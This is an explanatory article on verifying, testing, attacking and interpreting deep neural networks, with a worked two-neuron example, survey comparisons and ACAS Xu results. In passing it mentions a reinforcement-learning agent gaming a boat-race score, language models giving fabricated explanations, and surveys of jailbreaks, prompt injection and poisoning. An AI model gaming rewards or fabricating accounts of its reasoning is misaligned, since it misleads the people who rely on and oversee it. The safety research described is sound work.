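# Safety and trustworthiness of deep neural networks: verification, testing, adversarial robustness and interpretability

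## Why deep networks are hard to trust, and four responses

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Programmers design the structure of the chain, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, often many millions of them, by fitting them to examples. Such networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012, when one had an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) cites this result as the start of the boom. Engineers have since put networks into cars, medical software, malware scanners and prototypes of aircraft collision avoidance systems.

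A deep network can be right nearly all the time and still fail on an input that looks ordinary, and its developers often can't say why. Researchers address this in four ways. They prove properties of the network (verification), check its behaviour on a sample of inputs (testing), attack it and harden it against attacks (adversarial robustness), and explain its behaviour (interpretability).

### What a network computes

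A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. The input layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum z. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several. In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron uses the ReLU. A classifier has one output neuron for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output.

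Without the activation function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which could represent very little but would be easy to analyse. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) attributes the difficulty of proving anything about networks to the activation function.

Training sets a network's weights. Engineers collect inputs with known right answers, start from more or less arbitrary weights and run the inputs through the network. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats. Zeiler and Fergus went through 1.3 million images 70 times, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. Engineers also hold back some examples as a test set, and the network's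 accuracy is the share of these it gets right after training. Accuracy is a fair estimate of performance on inputs that resemble the test set, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer for any particular new input and reveals little about performance on rare ones.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

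The output is f = h1 − h2. The class is A if f is at least 0, and B otherwise. This is equivalent to the largest-output rule with h1 as the score for A, h2 as the score for B, and ties going to A. Nobody trained this network, but it is otherwise an ordinary ReLU network with weights of 1 and −1 and biases of 0.

The reference input is (0.5, 0.5). There x1 + x2 = 1, so h1 = 1, and x1 − x2 = 0, so h2 = 0, which gives f = 1 and class A. Two more points show how the output moves:

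| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | f | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| (0.7, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | B |

When both hidden neurons are above zero, f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, so f depends only on x2. Elsewhere the formula is different, because one or both neurons output zero.

Determining which answers are right requires an oracle in addition to this arithmetic. An oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer for an input, such as a human label or a rule. For the small network, the oracle is the assumption that the correct answer is A for every input within 0.55 of (0.5, 0.5). We assume nothing about inputs farther away, so the network's answer of B at (0.7, −0.1) may be right or wrong.

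Whether two points are within 0.55 of each other depends on how one measures distance. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) list the usual measures in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. From (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, −0.1), the coordinates change by 0.2 and 0.6. The L∞ distance is the largest change, 0.6. The L1 distance is the sum of the changes, 0.8, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, about 0.63. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed, 2, though strictly speaking it isn't a norm.

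Unless stated otherwise, distance from here on means L∞. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input is then the set of all inputs that differ from it by at most ε in each coordinate. For a network with two inputs, this ball is a square. With ε = 0.55 around the reference input, both coordinates run from −0.05 to 1.05. For a picture of 784 pixels, the ball is a cube in 784 dimensions. Researchers use such balls to approximate the set of inputs that look the same to a person, but the approximation is rough. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many coordinates by a lot, yet no viewer would notice.

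### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Engineers who certify aircraft software start from written requirements. They trace each requirement to lines of code and run tests to show that the code meets it, using coverage measures to check how much of the code the tests have exercised. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace firms Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describes how this process breaks down at almost every step for learned systems.

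First, a deep network has weights in place of the rules that people write for a conventional program. An engineer can't tell from a weight what requirement it serves, or identify the weights that implement a given requirement. As Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore*, developers influence what a network does only indirectly, through the training data, the input features and the architecture. According to the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". A reviewer therefore has to judge the data as well as the program.

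Deep networks also lack a full specification to check against. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving rule as an example: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the system shall not accelerate. The second half is easy to write as a condition on the output (acceleration at most zero). The first half has to be a condition on the input, a colour image of 900 by 256 pixels, or 691,200 numbers. The numbers that represent "a vehicle in the same lane" vary with the type and colour of the vehicle, the curve of the road, worn paint, lighting and much else, and no existing specification method covers that range. If someone could write the condition down, there would be much less reason to train a network.

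The most popular partial specification is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the answer. More training data does not reliably ensure even this. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that the requirement covers every point in the perturbation ball, and almost none of those points are in any data set. So somebody has to state the requirement separately and then check it.

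Code coverage measures also lose their meaning. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Huang writes a neuron as program code, with a loop that adds up the weighted inputs and a single "if" that keeps the sum when it is positive. Every neuron runs the same few lines. When the small network receives its reference input, the sum for h1 is 1, so the "if" succeeds, while the sum for h2 is 0, so it fails. This one test runs every line of the neuron code and takes its only branch both ways, but the tester learns almost nothing about other inputs. In most of the real networks that Pei and colleagues tried, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

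Inspecting a network neuron by neuron, the way a reviewer reads code line by line, does little to ease these problems because a single neuron rarely determines the output. In the table above, h1 is 0.6 in two rows, but the class is A in one and B in the other. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied trained image classifiers and found that the images most strongly activating a given neuron shared a visible trait, such as a rounded lower stroke in handwritten digits. But the images most strongly activating a random mixture of neurons looked just as coherent as a group. The researchers judged coherence by eye, so this is only suggestive evidence that meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

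Researchers who surveyed the field concluded as early as 2003 that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification", according to a 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*. In December 2026, the planned aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, is still a draft. The *WG 114* page of EUROCAE, the European standards body, lists a target date of 31 December.

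### How the four strands began

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) applied verification to neural networks, aiming to prove that a network's output always stays within given bounds. They replaced the network with a coarser version that is easier to analyse and is built so that if it is safe, the original is too. If the coarse version fails on an input that the original handles correctly, the method makes it slightly finer and tries again. Their test network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. It had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples.

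Seven years later Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, at a time when dedicated tools typically handled 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Their 45 networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs describe the speeds and courses of two aircraft, so engineers could write down real requirements, such as that the advisory must be "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. This is probably a large part of why the advance came there and not in image recognition. Verification means checking whether a stated property holds for every input in a given set; for the small network, whether the class is A everywhere in a ball around (0.5, 0.5). This is hard because there can be so many cases. Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero, which makes up to four combinations for the small network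 and up to 2^300 for one of the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

Interpretability researchers ask why a network gives the answer it gives, in terms of its input or the computation inside it. Their work on image classifiers grew rapidly from the end of 2013. Zeiler and Fergus argued that without an understanding of why networks work, improving them is trial and error. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the network's output changed. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a ball, the answer changed to "tennis ball". They also traced the activity of inner layers back to patterns of pixels, which revealed flaws in the design that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Fixing those flaws produced a more accurate network, which is decent evidence that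 the pictures showed something real. A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of a class.

That same December, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that a network gets wrong although the correct answer has not changed. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's answer. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced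 accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the failures are in small pockets of the input space that random sampling is unlikely to hit, which would explain why test sets had missed them.

Between 2% and 87% of the altered digits also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, depending on the pair of networks, so the failures are not just quirks of one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause either. The search for a cause continues, most recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Work on adversarial robustness is about how small a change can make a network fail, and whether better training can make the network harder to break. For the small network, the attacker's task is to find an input within 0.55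 of (0.5, 0.5) that the network classifies as B.

DeepXplore introduced systematic testing of deep networks in 2017. Pei and colleagues thought adversarial examples were too narrow a way to look for faults, because the changes to an input must be invisible or a person has to check each result. They proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests pushes above a threshold. To find errors without knowing the correct output, they ran several networks built for the same task on the same input and looked for disagreements, since at least one network must then be wrong. A driving network that steered correctly on one image steered into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. On average, their tool took about a second on a laptop to find an input that exposed an error.

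Testers must decide which inputs to try and how much confidence the results justify. Neuron coverage was meant to help with the second decision, but whether it does is still disputed. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that exercising neurons is not the same as covering the situations that matter for safety, and that nobody yet has a coverage measure for networks by which more tests reliably justify more confidence.

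## How surveys have divided the field

The division into four strands comes from Huang and colleagues, who posted their survey in December 2018 and published a revised version in *Computer Science Review* in 2020. They review 202 papers, most of which appeared after 2017. Other surveys divide much of the same literature differently. The choice of categories matters because a problem without its own heading is easy to overlook.

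### Certification plus explanation

Huang and colleagues assume that a network's trustworthiness depends on certification, which gives users confidence that the network is correct, and explanation, which helps them understand it. They count verification and testing as certification, and interpretability as explanation. They put attack and defence in neither category. Attacks can show that a network isn't robust but can't guarantee that it is, and most defences against attackers who can see inside the network had already been broken. Work on attack and defence can therefore inform certification, but it doesn't produce clear assurance evidence.

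Within verification, they sort methods by the type of guarantee. Suppose someone wants to know whether the small network answers A everywhere within 0.2 of (0.5, 0.5):

- A method with a deterministic guarantee answers yes or no.
- A method with a one-sided guarantee calculates a number that f can't fall below in that square. If the number is at least 0, the property holds. If it is negative, the question stays open, because the true minimum may be higher.
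- A method with converging bounds calculates both a lower and an upper limit on the minimum of f, and narrows the gap the longer it runs.
- A method with a statistical guarantee gives a probability that the property holds.

Stronger guarantees generally went with smaller networks. One-sided methods could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, when leading networks had millions. Some methods with converging bounds could handle networks that large but had other restrictions. DeepGO, for example, could vary only a limited number of input dimensions at once. The statistical category is also weaker than its name suggests, since it includes CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on robustness from a sample of gradients (measures of how fast the output changes). The machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow objected that this estimate only approximates a lower bound, so it could exceed the true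 safe radius (the largest ε for which the answer stays the same throughout the perturbation ball).

The survey sorts testing methods mainly by their coverage criterion. Neuron coverage is the simplest. Other criteria measure how changes in one layer affect the next (an idea adapted from a NASA standard for testing critical software), how unfamiliar the test inputs are compared with the training data, or how well the tests cover conditions such as weather and landscape. All the testing methods in the survey relate to local robustness, meaning robustness around particular inputs, which is a much narrower purpose than testing has in ordinary software engineering.

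The survey groups interpretability methods by whether they explain a single decision, the trained model, or the flow of information through the network during training. Of the 29 entries in its comparison of these methods, 19 concern single decisions. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, has no category of its own, and this omission is probably the most outdated part of the scheme.

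The strands also overlap, despite their separate headings. The survey includes a 2018 method by Wicker and colleagues in its comparisons of verification, testing and attacks. The method divides the input space into boxes and tests one input from each. With large boxes, this is ordinary testing. If the boxes are small enough relative to how fast the network's output can change, every input in a box must get the same answer as the one tested, so the tests together amount to a proof. If a tested input is misclassified and lies close to a correctly classified one, it is an adversarial example.

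### Eleven challenges from 2020

Huang and colleagues end with eleven challenges, which are a useful yardstick for later work:

1. **Distance metrics closer to human perception.** Measures that better match what looks similar to a person were hard to compute or to use with gradients.
2. **Improvement to robustness.** Verifiers and testers find failures, but it was unclear how to use these to repair a network, other than by adding them to the training data.
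3. **Other machine learning models.** Most work concerned image classifiers, with much less on networks that process sequences or learn by trial and reward.
4. **Verification completeness.** Researchers need a common language for stating many kinds of property. (Completeness here refers to the range of properties, not to whether a verifier can settle every case.)
5. **Scalable verification with tighter bounds.** Exact methods were too slow for large networks, and faster ones gave loose bounds.
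6. **Validation of testing approaches.** Nobody had adequately shown that coverage criteria borrowed from software testing work for networks.
7. **Learning-enabled systems.** Evidence about a network has to support claims about the whole system, for instance that it will work correctly for the next 100 days with probability above 99%.
8. **Distributional shift, out-of-distribution detection and run-time monitoring.** Networks in use meet inputs unlike their training data, and the system should detect this.
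9. **Unifying formulation of interpretability.** Without a consistent definition, it is hard to compare explanation methods.
10. **Application of interpretability to other tasks.** Explanations might suggest new properties to verify and better tests.
11. **Human-in-the-loop.** Little work asked how users could help make a network more trustworthy.

Some of these raise problems for the survey's own definition of trustworthiness. If verification covers few properties, nobody has validated the coverage criteria, and interpretability has no agreed definition, the fact that a network is "certified and explained" is weak evidence that it can be trusted.

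### Is that enough for trust?

The small network shows why a certificate and an explanation may not be enough. Within 0.2 of (0.5, 0.5), x2 is at least 0.3, so x1 + x2 is larger than x1 − x2, h1 can't be smaller than h2, and the class is always A. This proves the answer and explains it about as fully as anyone could ask. But it gives no reason to trust the network at (0.7, −0.1), where nobody has specified the right answer. A certificate covers a stated property on stated inputs, which is usually narrower than the task users rely on the network for.

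Certification can also fail for institutional reasons. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with competitors and put pressure on inspectors. US regulators certified the aircraft, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The paper also cites Volkswagen, which designed products to get past emissions monitors, so a pass revealed little about emissions on the road. Neither product was a neural network, and engineers at both companies could have explained how their products worked. Regulators and customers did not have that explanation, so it matters who receives it.

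Requiring a certificate to cover all the right properties and rest on honest evidence would reasonably exclude these certificates, but "certified" would then mean almost the same as "deserves trust", and the definition would no longer be informative.

The explanation half of the definition is even weaker. Huang and colleagues give each explanation a score between 0 and 1 according to how highly human users would rank it, and count it as valid if the score is close enough to 1. The definition doesn't require the explanation to match what the network computed. Users usually can't see the computation, so they could rank a plausible but false explanation highly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this problem in the language models of 2021, whose explanations were often fluent but "entirely fabricated" and changed when someone asked again.

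In principle, a network can deserve trust without an explanation. The proofs by Katz and colleagues about collision avoidance networks hold whether or not anyone knows why the networks behave as they do. If someone had proved every property that matters for a task, an explanation would add little to the case for relying on the network. In practice, nobody has a full list of properties for most tasks, and explanations can help to find the missing ones, as the tenth challenge suggests. There may also be other reasons to require explanations. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, point to a right to explanation under the EU's data protection law, and a person refused a loan may want a reason even if the decision was correct.

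The survey's own remarks on trust support the same point. Huang and colleagues describe trust as a belief, attitude, intention or behaviour, and generally as one party's subjective evaluation of another on a particular matter. They quote a 1995 definition from organisation theory, by Mayer and co-authors, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The definition doesn't mention explanation. Huang and colleagues add that trust is likely to rise and fall as people interact with a network.

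All this describes the user's state of mind, but trustworthiness is supposed to be a property of the network. Someone may trust a bad network because its explanations read well, or give up on a good one after a single strange answer. So it seems a mistake to treat more trust as the goal, as Huang and colleagues do when they describe all the techniques they review as ways to improve it. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better goal, which is for people to know when to trust a system and when to override it.

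The survey counts testing as certification but leaves out attacks, which is also hard to justify. Both run the network on chosen inputs, and a wrong output proves that the network has a fault, while correct outputs show much less. Several of the testing methods in the survey use attack algorithms to generate their tests. The main difference is that a tester can report coverage, but according to the survey's sixth challenge, the coverage measures still needed validation.

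*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Li, Xie and Li, 2020) gives a better account of attacks, treating attack and verification as two ways to estimate how robust a network is. Attacks tend to overestimate robustness because they may miss failures, while verifiers tend to underestimate it because they may be unable to prove something true. An attack that always found an adversarial example whenever one existed would be a complete verifier. On this view, a failed attack is still weak evidence of safety, but the attack supplies an upper limit on robustness that a proof can be compared with.

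### Other ways to divide the work

Some surveys cover fewer topics in more detail. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) covers only verification. More recent surveys cover large models, including the language models behind chatbots. The main examples are *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025, last revised in April 2026) and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) covers how to evaluate the safety of language models.

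| Survey | Categories | Papers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Verification, testing, attack and defence, interpretability | 202 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Property tested, component tested, testing workflow, application | 144 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reachability, optimisation, search | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Complete or incomplete verification, deterministic or probabilistic verification, robust training | Not stated (benchmark of over 20 methods) |
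| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Not stated |
| Ma and colleagues | Six types of model or system, then attacks and defences | 706 |
| Wang and colleagues | Data, pre-training, post-training, deployment and commercial use | Over 800 |
| *The Scales of Justitia* | Why, what, where and how to evaluate | Not stated |

Zhang and colleagues look for faults in the training data, the learning program and the software framework. Huang and colleagues mostly start from a finished network, so a mislabelled data set or a bug in a software library has no obvious place in their scheme. Zhang and colleagues also treat interpretability as a property to test, alongside correctness, robustness, fairness, privacy and efficiency. This usefully raises the question of how people who propose an explanation method know that it works. Formal verification is outside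 the scope of Zhang and colleagues' survey.

Their counts also show that research was concentrated in a few areas. About 120 of the 144 papers tested supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Three tested unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, and one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ninety-three papers tested correctness or robustness, while only a few tested interpretability, privacy or efficiency. Zhang and colleagues ran 81 keyword searches, followed up references and emailed the researchers whose papers they had found, so the imbalance probably reflects the field in mid-2019 and not just their own interests.

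Liu and colleagues sort verifiers by how they work. Reachability methods calculate, layer by layer, which outputs a set of inputs can produce. Optimisation methods encode the network's arithmetic as constraints and check whether the property can be violated under them. Search methods look for a counterexample, usually in combination with reachability or optimisation. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, therefore falls under search combined with optimisation, whereas Huang and colleagues list it under deterministic guarantees. Sorting by technique is more useful to someone building a verifier, and sorting by guarantee is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust its answers.

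Liu and colleagues also list what they leave out, including test generation, training methods, rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and closed-loop safety. Closed-loop safety means that a system stays safe when a network controls it step after step. This omission matters for aircraft and cars, because a proof about each separate output doesn't by itself show that the vehicle stays safe.

Li and colleagues use "certified" more narrowly than Huang and colleagues, to mean a proof, or a guarantee with a stated high probability such as 99.9%, that no attack within a given perturbation ball can change the answer. This definition excludes testing. They put verification and robust training side by side because ordinary networks are hard to verify. Exact verification is too slow for networks of common size, and faster methods often give bounds too loose to be useful, but suitable training can produce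 a network for which the fast methods succeed. Huang and colleagues discuss most such training under defence, so their readers could miss this connection. However, the scheme of Li and colleagues has little room for failures unrelated to small changes to an input.

Hendrycks and colleagues organise their research agenda by problem. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, and monitoring means detecting misuse, unreliable answers and hidden behaviour. Alignment means building systems that pursue human values that are hard to specify, and systemic safety covers risks in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this agenda as wider in scope than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that concentrated on alignment and robustness.

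The biggest addition to Huang and colleagues' scheme is alignment. Verification, testing and attacks all need someone to supply a property or a correct answer, and they can't show that it was the right one to ask for. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an agent in a boat racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. A proof that the agent would score highly would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent would race as intended. They also doubt that research should concentrate so heavily on small perturbations, because a malware writer only needs to evade the detector, and the program doesn't have to resemble a harmless one. Organising by problem makes methods harder to compare. Certified robustness, for instance, is one suggestion among many.

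The large-model surveys give the most space to attacks, defences and evaluation. Ma and colleagues cover jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), poisoned training data, theft of models and data, and inputs designed to waste energy and time, along with defences against each where any exist. Their headings make it easy to look up a threat, but don't separate defences backed by proof from those that have only withstood the attacks tried so far. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier surveys concentrated on single stages, such as fine-tuning or deployment. Their life-cycle division shows where a fault can enter, but it also shows little about how strong the evidence is that the fault is gone. *The Scales of Justitia* lists robustness alongside toxicity, ethics, bias and truthfulness, most of which have no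 equivalent of a perturbation ball. Huang and other co-authors nevertheless kept verification as a heading when they later surveyed language models.

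## What it means for a network to be safe

Researchers have to write down a property before they can prove, test or attack it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general form of a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the network's inputs and one on its outputs. The property holds if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. The value of a proof therefore depends on the choice of conditions.

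### Four properties and how they are related

Huang and colleagues define four properties, each for a region of inputs that is usually a perturbation ball:

- **Local robustness:** the network gives the same class everywhere in the region.
- **Output reachability:** the exact set of outputs that the network produces on the region.
- **Interval bounds:** a range that contains all of those outputs, and possibly others. With several outputs, the range becomes a convex set (one without dents or holes).
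- **Lipschitz bound:** a limit on how fast the output can change. The best such limit is the largest ratio of change in output to distance between inputs, over all pairs of inputs in the region.

In the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5), both inputs to the small network run from 0.3 to 0.7, and f is the smaller of 2·x2 and x1 + x2.

| Property | Small network, within 0.2 of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|
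| Local robustness | Holds, with class A throughout |
| Output reachability | f takes every value from 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Interval bounds | 0.6 to 1.4 is the tightest range, but 0 to 2 is also valid |
| Lipschitz bound | f changes by at most 2 per unit of distance |

The reachable set gives the interval bounds and is enough to check robustness, since the class is A wherever f is at least 0. A Lipschitz bound also gives an interval. At the centre f is 1, no point is more than 0.2 away, and the slope is at most 2, so f lies between 0.6 and 1.4. This interval is exact here but usually too wide, because the calculation applies the steepest slope in the region everywhere. Computing the exact reachable set from a Lipschitz bound takes more elaborate algorithms.

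An interval can prove robustness but not disprove it. We can infer almost nothing about the other three from robustness alone, because "always A" allows any outputs that aren't negative.

### The safe radius of the small network

If x2 is at least 0, then x1 + x2 is at least as large as x1 − x2. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so h1 is at least h2, and f is never negative. In the ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5), x2 runs from 0 to 1, so the class is A everywhere. Any larger ball contains points with x1 = 0.5 and x2 just below 0, where f = 2·x2 is negative and the class is B. The safe radius is therefore exactly 0.5.

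The oracle requires A within 0.55 of the reference input, so the network is wrong in a thin strip. The point (0.5, −0.04) is an adversarial example because it is 0.54 from the reference input and has f = −0.08.

### What robustness leaves out

A network that gives every input the same label has an unlimited safe radius but is useless. Conversely, accurate networks are often not robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. One set of problems used three traffic-sign classifiers, the best of which got 96% of German signs right. The tools had to prove or disprove robustness around three images per classifier, at five radii each. They found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases and did not prove robustness in any.

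Training for robustness narrows the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy but doesn't close it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly throughout the ball. The contest also included classifiers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255 (two brightness steps out of 255), one of them classified 85% of test pictures correctly but had a certified accuracy of only 60%. For a narrower network, the figures were 84% and 66%. The narrower network may not be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the pictures for the wide network and on 7% for the narrow one.

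Robustness is easily confused with generalisation, reliability, security and safety. Generalisation is average accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the training data, whereas robustness concerns the worst case in a ball around an input. Reliability is how rarely a system fails over a period of real use, so it depends on what the system encounters. Security concerns attackers, who may steal the model or tamper with its training data without altering the inputs it receives in use. Safety concerns harm and depends on the whole system. A misread image does no harm if the car still brakes on its radar signal, and worn brakes can cause a crash even when the classifier is perfect.

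### From "robust in small balls" to "safe"

Few researchers would state the following argument outright, but robustness proofs need something like it if they are to count as evidence of safety:

1. Inputs within ε of each other look the same to a person, so they have the same correct answer.
2. The reference input at the centre of each ball has the correct label.
3. The inputs that the network meets in use lie inside balls that somebody has checked.
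4. Errors outside those balls do not matter.

If all this is true, the network is right wherever it matters.

The distance between two images often doesn't match how different they look to a person. It can be large when they look alike and small when they look different. Huang and colleagues describe a driving controller that turned left instead of right after researchers added rain to the road image. A driver would see the same road, but rain changes many pixels by more than any small ε. Rotating a picture by a few degrees does the same. The choice of distance also matters. In another of their examples, changing one pixel made a classifier confuse a red traffic light with a green one. That is the smallest possible change in L0 distance, but it can be a very large one in L∞.

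A ball can also be too big. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every picture is within 0.5 of the uniform grey picture with every pixel at 0.5. The balls of radius 0.5 around a cat and around a lorry therefore both contain that grey picture, and no classifier can label it as both. Robustness around both pictures at that radius is neither possible nor desirable. In the small network, if the correct answer at (0.7, −0.1) is B, robustness at radius 0.6 would require an error.

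No single ε suits all inputs either. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs of one aircraft network and found that the safe radius around one was between 0.025 and 0.05, while the network was robust at ε = 0.1 around others. They concluded that acceptable thresholds must be set separately for each input.

Researchers have tried to replace the ball of allowed changes around an input with more physically realistic changes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a camera in a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. The specification lets each pixel independently take any value between the lowest and highest it reaches during the movement. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted 6, but no camera movement may be able to produce the images that refute them. Another benchmark uses a generative network to make slanted versions of handwritten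 digits, and tests whether a classifier gets all of them right. The tools settled all 72 cases and proved 64. Those proofs cover the slants that the generative network has learned to draw, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

**Is the reference input labelled correctly?** Local robustness requires only that the network's answer stay constant, even if it is wrong. If the true class at (0.5, 0.5) were B, the derivation of the safe radius would still be valid, but it would prove that the network is wrong throughout the square. Huang and colleagues set labelling errors aside as part of the error that no classifier can remove, which is reasonable in a survey of methods. Someone using a proof as safety evidence can't ignore these errors, but can at least have people recheck the reference inputs. Correct labelling is the only one of the four premises that a careful team can simply make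 true.

Images that a network receives in use almost never lie near the ones that were checked. For a picture of 784 pixels, a ball of radius 0.1 around a checked image fills at most 0.2^784 of the input space, or about one part in 10^548. Comparing volumes exaggerates the problem, since real pictures occupy only a tiny part of that space. But two photographs of the same street taken a second apart will usually differ by more than a few brightness steps at every sharp edge.

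Certified accuracy is better read as a survey result. If future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, the network will probably be robust around a similar share of them. This reading replaces the premise about closeness with an assumption about the source of the inputs, which may fail if, for example, the test pictures were all taken in dry weather and it then rains. Seshia, Desai and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of assumption should be part of the specification.

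The problem can disappear when a network has few inputs. Another benchmark in the contest contains networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe. These networks have two to six inputs, and the property must hold at every state within given limits. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving that the property held in half of them.

Errors outside the balls clearly matter, as the rain example shows, and some errors inside them matter very little. Seshia and colleagues point out that misclassifications are not equally important, and that an attack's relevance is doubtful until its effect on the whole system is known. An emergency braking system that mistakes a van for a lorry at the same distance will brake in either case.

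A proposed alternative, "semantic robustness", requires the network to give similar answers for similar scenes. Each scene is described by features such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, which a renderer turns into an image. This would handle rain and rotation much better than a definition based on small pixel changes. However, it needs a renderer that draws the world accurately, so part of proving the network safe becomes proving that the renderer is accurate.

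### ACAS Xu: requirements that engineers could write down

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified don't depend on this argument. The system's designers first used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks were a prototype replacement of under 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation.

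Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. In that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

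Even here the specification needed correcting. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 also failed, but this was a real fault because the network's output differed from the lookup table, so they planned to retrain it.

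In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases in the contest, proving 139 and refuting 47. The contest uses the original properties, so at least 35 of the 47 refutations concern behaviour that Katz and colleagues had already accepted. The ten properties cover only certain encounters, one advisory at a time, so they don't guarantee that aircraft won't collide. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart.

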